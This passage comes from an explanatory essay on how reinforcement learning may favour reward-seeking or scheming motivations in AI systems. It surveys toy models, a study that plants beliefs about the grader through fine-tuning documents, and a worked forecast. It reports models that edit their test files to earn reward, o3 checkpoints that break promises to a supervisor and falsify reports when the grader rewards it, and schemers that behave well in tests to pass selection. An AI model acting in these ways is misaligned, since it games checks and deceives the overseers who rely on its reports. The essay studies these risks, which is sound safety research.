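Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) applies the same mathematics to cheating. In its model, honest attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and cheating always succeeds. If honest and dishonest attempts are equally common at first, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to do the task honestly and turns to cheating only after much more RL. Chance also matters, because real training estimates each step from a limited sample of attempts. Even from a favourable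 start, some simulated runs sampled cheating early and then learned it.

### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask whether training on more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely. In each environment, a model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on skills specific to that environment. Let s be its average reward when it reasons about reward, and u its average reward when it doesn't. The overall average is ps + (1 − p)u, and RL changes the log odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to

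p × (1 − p) × (s − u).

Both s and u improve with practice, up to the same ceiling. Reward-seeking spreads while s is higher than u, but stops if the local skills catch up. If p starts out very small, the local skills have plenty of time to catch up.

Training in more environments can change the result if progress in one carries over to others. Suppose, for illustration, that training in each environment produces a tenth as much progress towards reward-seeking in every other environment, while local skills do not carry over. With 101 environments trained together, reward-seeking advances 11 times as fast as with one, and local skills advance no faster. Reward-seeking can then win from a much lower starting probability. In simulations, each tenfold cut in that probability multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

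The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps at first and that it transfers at least as well as other skills, but neither is certain. One reader points out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The analysis also assumes that practicing a task without thinking about reward does not help a model that does think about it. The essay calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes testing the predictions on small language models in which researchers can set these quantities.

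### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

A reward-seeker and a model with the intended motivation behave the same way as long as the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
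2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used the style.
4. They subtracted the log odds of using the style in the copy that believed the other authority preferred it from the log odds in the copy that believed the grader did.

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over users'. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too. Instructions in the prompt would have been less reliable because a capable model might recognize the test.

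Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one. But the model trained to please users still sided slightly more with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four checkpoints from one capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over each of the three other authorities as the run progressed. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on simple Python problems but uncertain for some comparisons on more complex tasks.

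The researchers also replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap in log odds |
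|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results. The late checkpoint was often honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty in that condition is weak evidence of how it would behave under a different grader.

Finally, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward, which is called *reward hacking*. The models had learned to edit the files that tested their code. On simple Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents were about OpenAI, so they may have had less effect on Kimi,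 which another company made. The group that trained the two models had also noticed that Kimi was slower to learn to seek reward.

### What the measurement says about signal and bias

The o3 checkpoints share an architecture and a pretraining run, so the further RL is the most likely cause of the rise. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints learning more from the documents, and found that none accounted for the results. But the evidence comes from one run of one model family, and fine-tuning on the documents may have had unintended effects.

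Even if RL caused the rise, the training signal may not have favoured reward-seeking. If o3's graders sometimes rewarded behaviour the developers did not want, following the grader earned more reward than following the developers. If the graders rewarded only the intended behaviour, both motivations could have earned the same reward, and in that case the learning process itself must have favoured one of them. Comparing checkpoints does not show which of these happened.

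The training signal clearly favoured editing the tests in the models trained to cheat. It did not require them to adopt the grader's unrelated style preferences, and the documents did not mention their ways of cheating. A narrow habit of editing test files would have earned the same reward, so the models' increased sensitivity to the grader in general suggests a bias towards a broader motivation, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

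The measurement can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. It also doesn't show that a single motivation dominates. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misbehaviour of current systems as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking but still somewhat incoherent.

### A worked forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how reward and prior combine. Suppose that before RL, the intended motivation drives 90 per cent of a coding agent's decisions. The reward is flawed, so this motivation earns an average of 0.90, while reward-seeking and scheming both earn 1.00. After an amount n of RL, let each motivation's share of decisions be proportional to

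prior share × exp(n × average reward).

This has the same form as the formula for RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a larger n corresponds to a weaker penalty.

| Motivation | Prior share | Average reward | Share at n = 40 | Share at n = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 0.90 | 31.3% | 1.3% |
| Narrower drives | 8% | 0.96 | 30.7% | 13.8% |
| Reward-seeking | 1.5% | 1.00 | 28.5% | 63.7% |
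| Scheming | 0.5% | 1.00 | 9.5% | 21.2% |

At the start, the odds are 60 to 1 in favour of the intended motivation over reward-seeking. At n = 40, the reward gap of 0.10 has shifted the odds toward reward-seeking by a factor of exp(40 × 0.10), or about 55, so the two are nearly equal. Doubling the amount of RL applies the same factor again, which makes reward-seeking about 50 times as common as the intended motivation.

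Reward-seeking overtakes the intended motivation when n reaches log(60)/0.10, or about 41. If better midtraining raised the starting odds tenfold, to 600 to 1, this would happen at about 64. If developers instead halved the reward gap, it would happen at about 82, and if they removed the gap, it would never happen. Improving the prior delays the shift to reward-seeking by a fixed amount of RL, while narrowing the reward gap slows the shift throughout training.

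The odds of reward-seeking over scheming stay at their prior value of 3 to 1 however much RL there is, because the two earn the same reward. If the prior shares were swapped, scheming would have 63.7 per cent at n = 80 and reward-seeking 21.2 per cent, with the same rewards in training. With the original prior shares, if the extra reasoning lowered a schemer's average reward even slightly, to 0.98, the odds in favour of reward-seeking would rise to about 7 to 1 at n = 40 and 15 to 1 at n = 80.

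The prediction also depends on the learning rule. Under the equation that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse, reward-seeking would increase its lead over scheming even if both earned equal rewards, and both would spread more slowly at first because they start out rare. To forecast a model's motivations, researchers would need to know the reward each motivation earns, its prior share, and how training changes that share. They can estimate some rewards by checking a grader for errors, but nobody has measured the prior odds of reward-seeking against scheming.

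### What the behavioural selection model leaves out

Oliver Habryka objects in a comment that Mallen and Shlegeris's essay omits reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. A system that thinks about its own goals may revise them in ways that training never selected. Mallen agreed in 2026 that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations and regretted not making this clearer. Mallen also expects motivations to change during deployment as AI systems share memories and ideas, much as culture has shaped human motivations in ways that evolution alone doesn't explain.

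Redwood Research gives two reasons why fitness-seeking might not last if a system reflects on it. First, a system has little reason to preserve short-term goals, so even a weak long-term goal could prevail. Second, "reward" has no obvious meaning in many of the situations a powerful system might face.

Mallen and Shlegeris warn that their approach will not be very helpful if motivations depend heavily on the path of training. For example, if early penalties teach an agent never to try a certain kind of cheating, it won't discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward, and a graph of one typical task will not show this.

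Developers also select models after training by testing them and deciding which to deploy. This selection can work against reward-seekers, but it can favour schemers that behave well in tests. The causal graph can include this step, but each addition requires more guesses about fitness.

### Comparison with the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, about how AI might develop over the following years. In the accompanying *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what goals the scenario's imagined system Agent-3 would have. Agent-3 can do all the work of a research engineer, and its training consists mostly of automatically graded tasks. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several goals can be prominent at once, so the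 estimates add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, including goals such as power and knowledge | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

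All three also gave at least 80 per cent to Agent-3 following different goals in different situations, which resembles a mixture of context-dependent drives. Schemers have no row of their own because the forecast classifies systems by their ultimate goals, and many of these goals could give a system a reason to scheme.

The forecast treats an unintended version of the developers' goals as a separate possibility. For example, a model might keep the goal of honesty but come to interpret it loosely, because the strict interpretation gets in the way of its tasks. Such a goal could have a high prior and a high reward. If we add it to the worked forecast with an average reward of 0.99, and move 20 points of prior share to it from the intended motivation, it would drive 73 per cent of decisions at n = 40 and 79 per cent at n = 80. The answer therefore also depends on which motivations the forecaster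 thinks to include.

Kokotajlo attributes the maze agents' preference for the corner over the cheese to inductive bias, and calls predicting such outcomes more an art than a science. The three estimates for reward-seeking range from 5 to 50 per cent, although all concern the same imagined system and training description.
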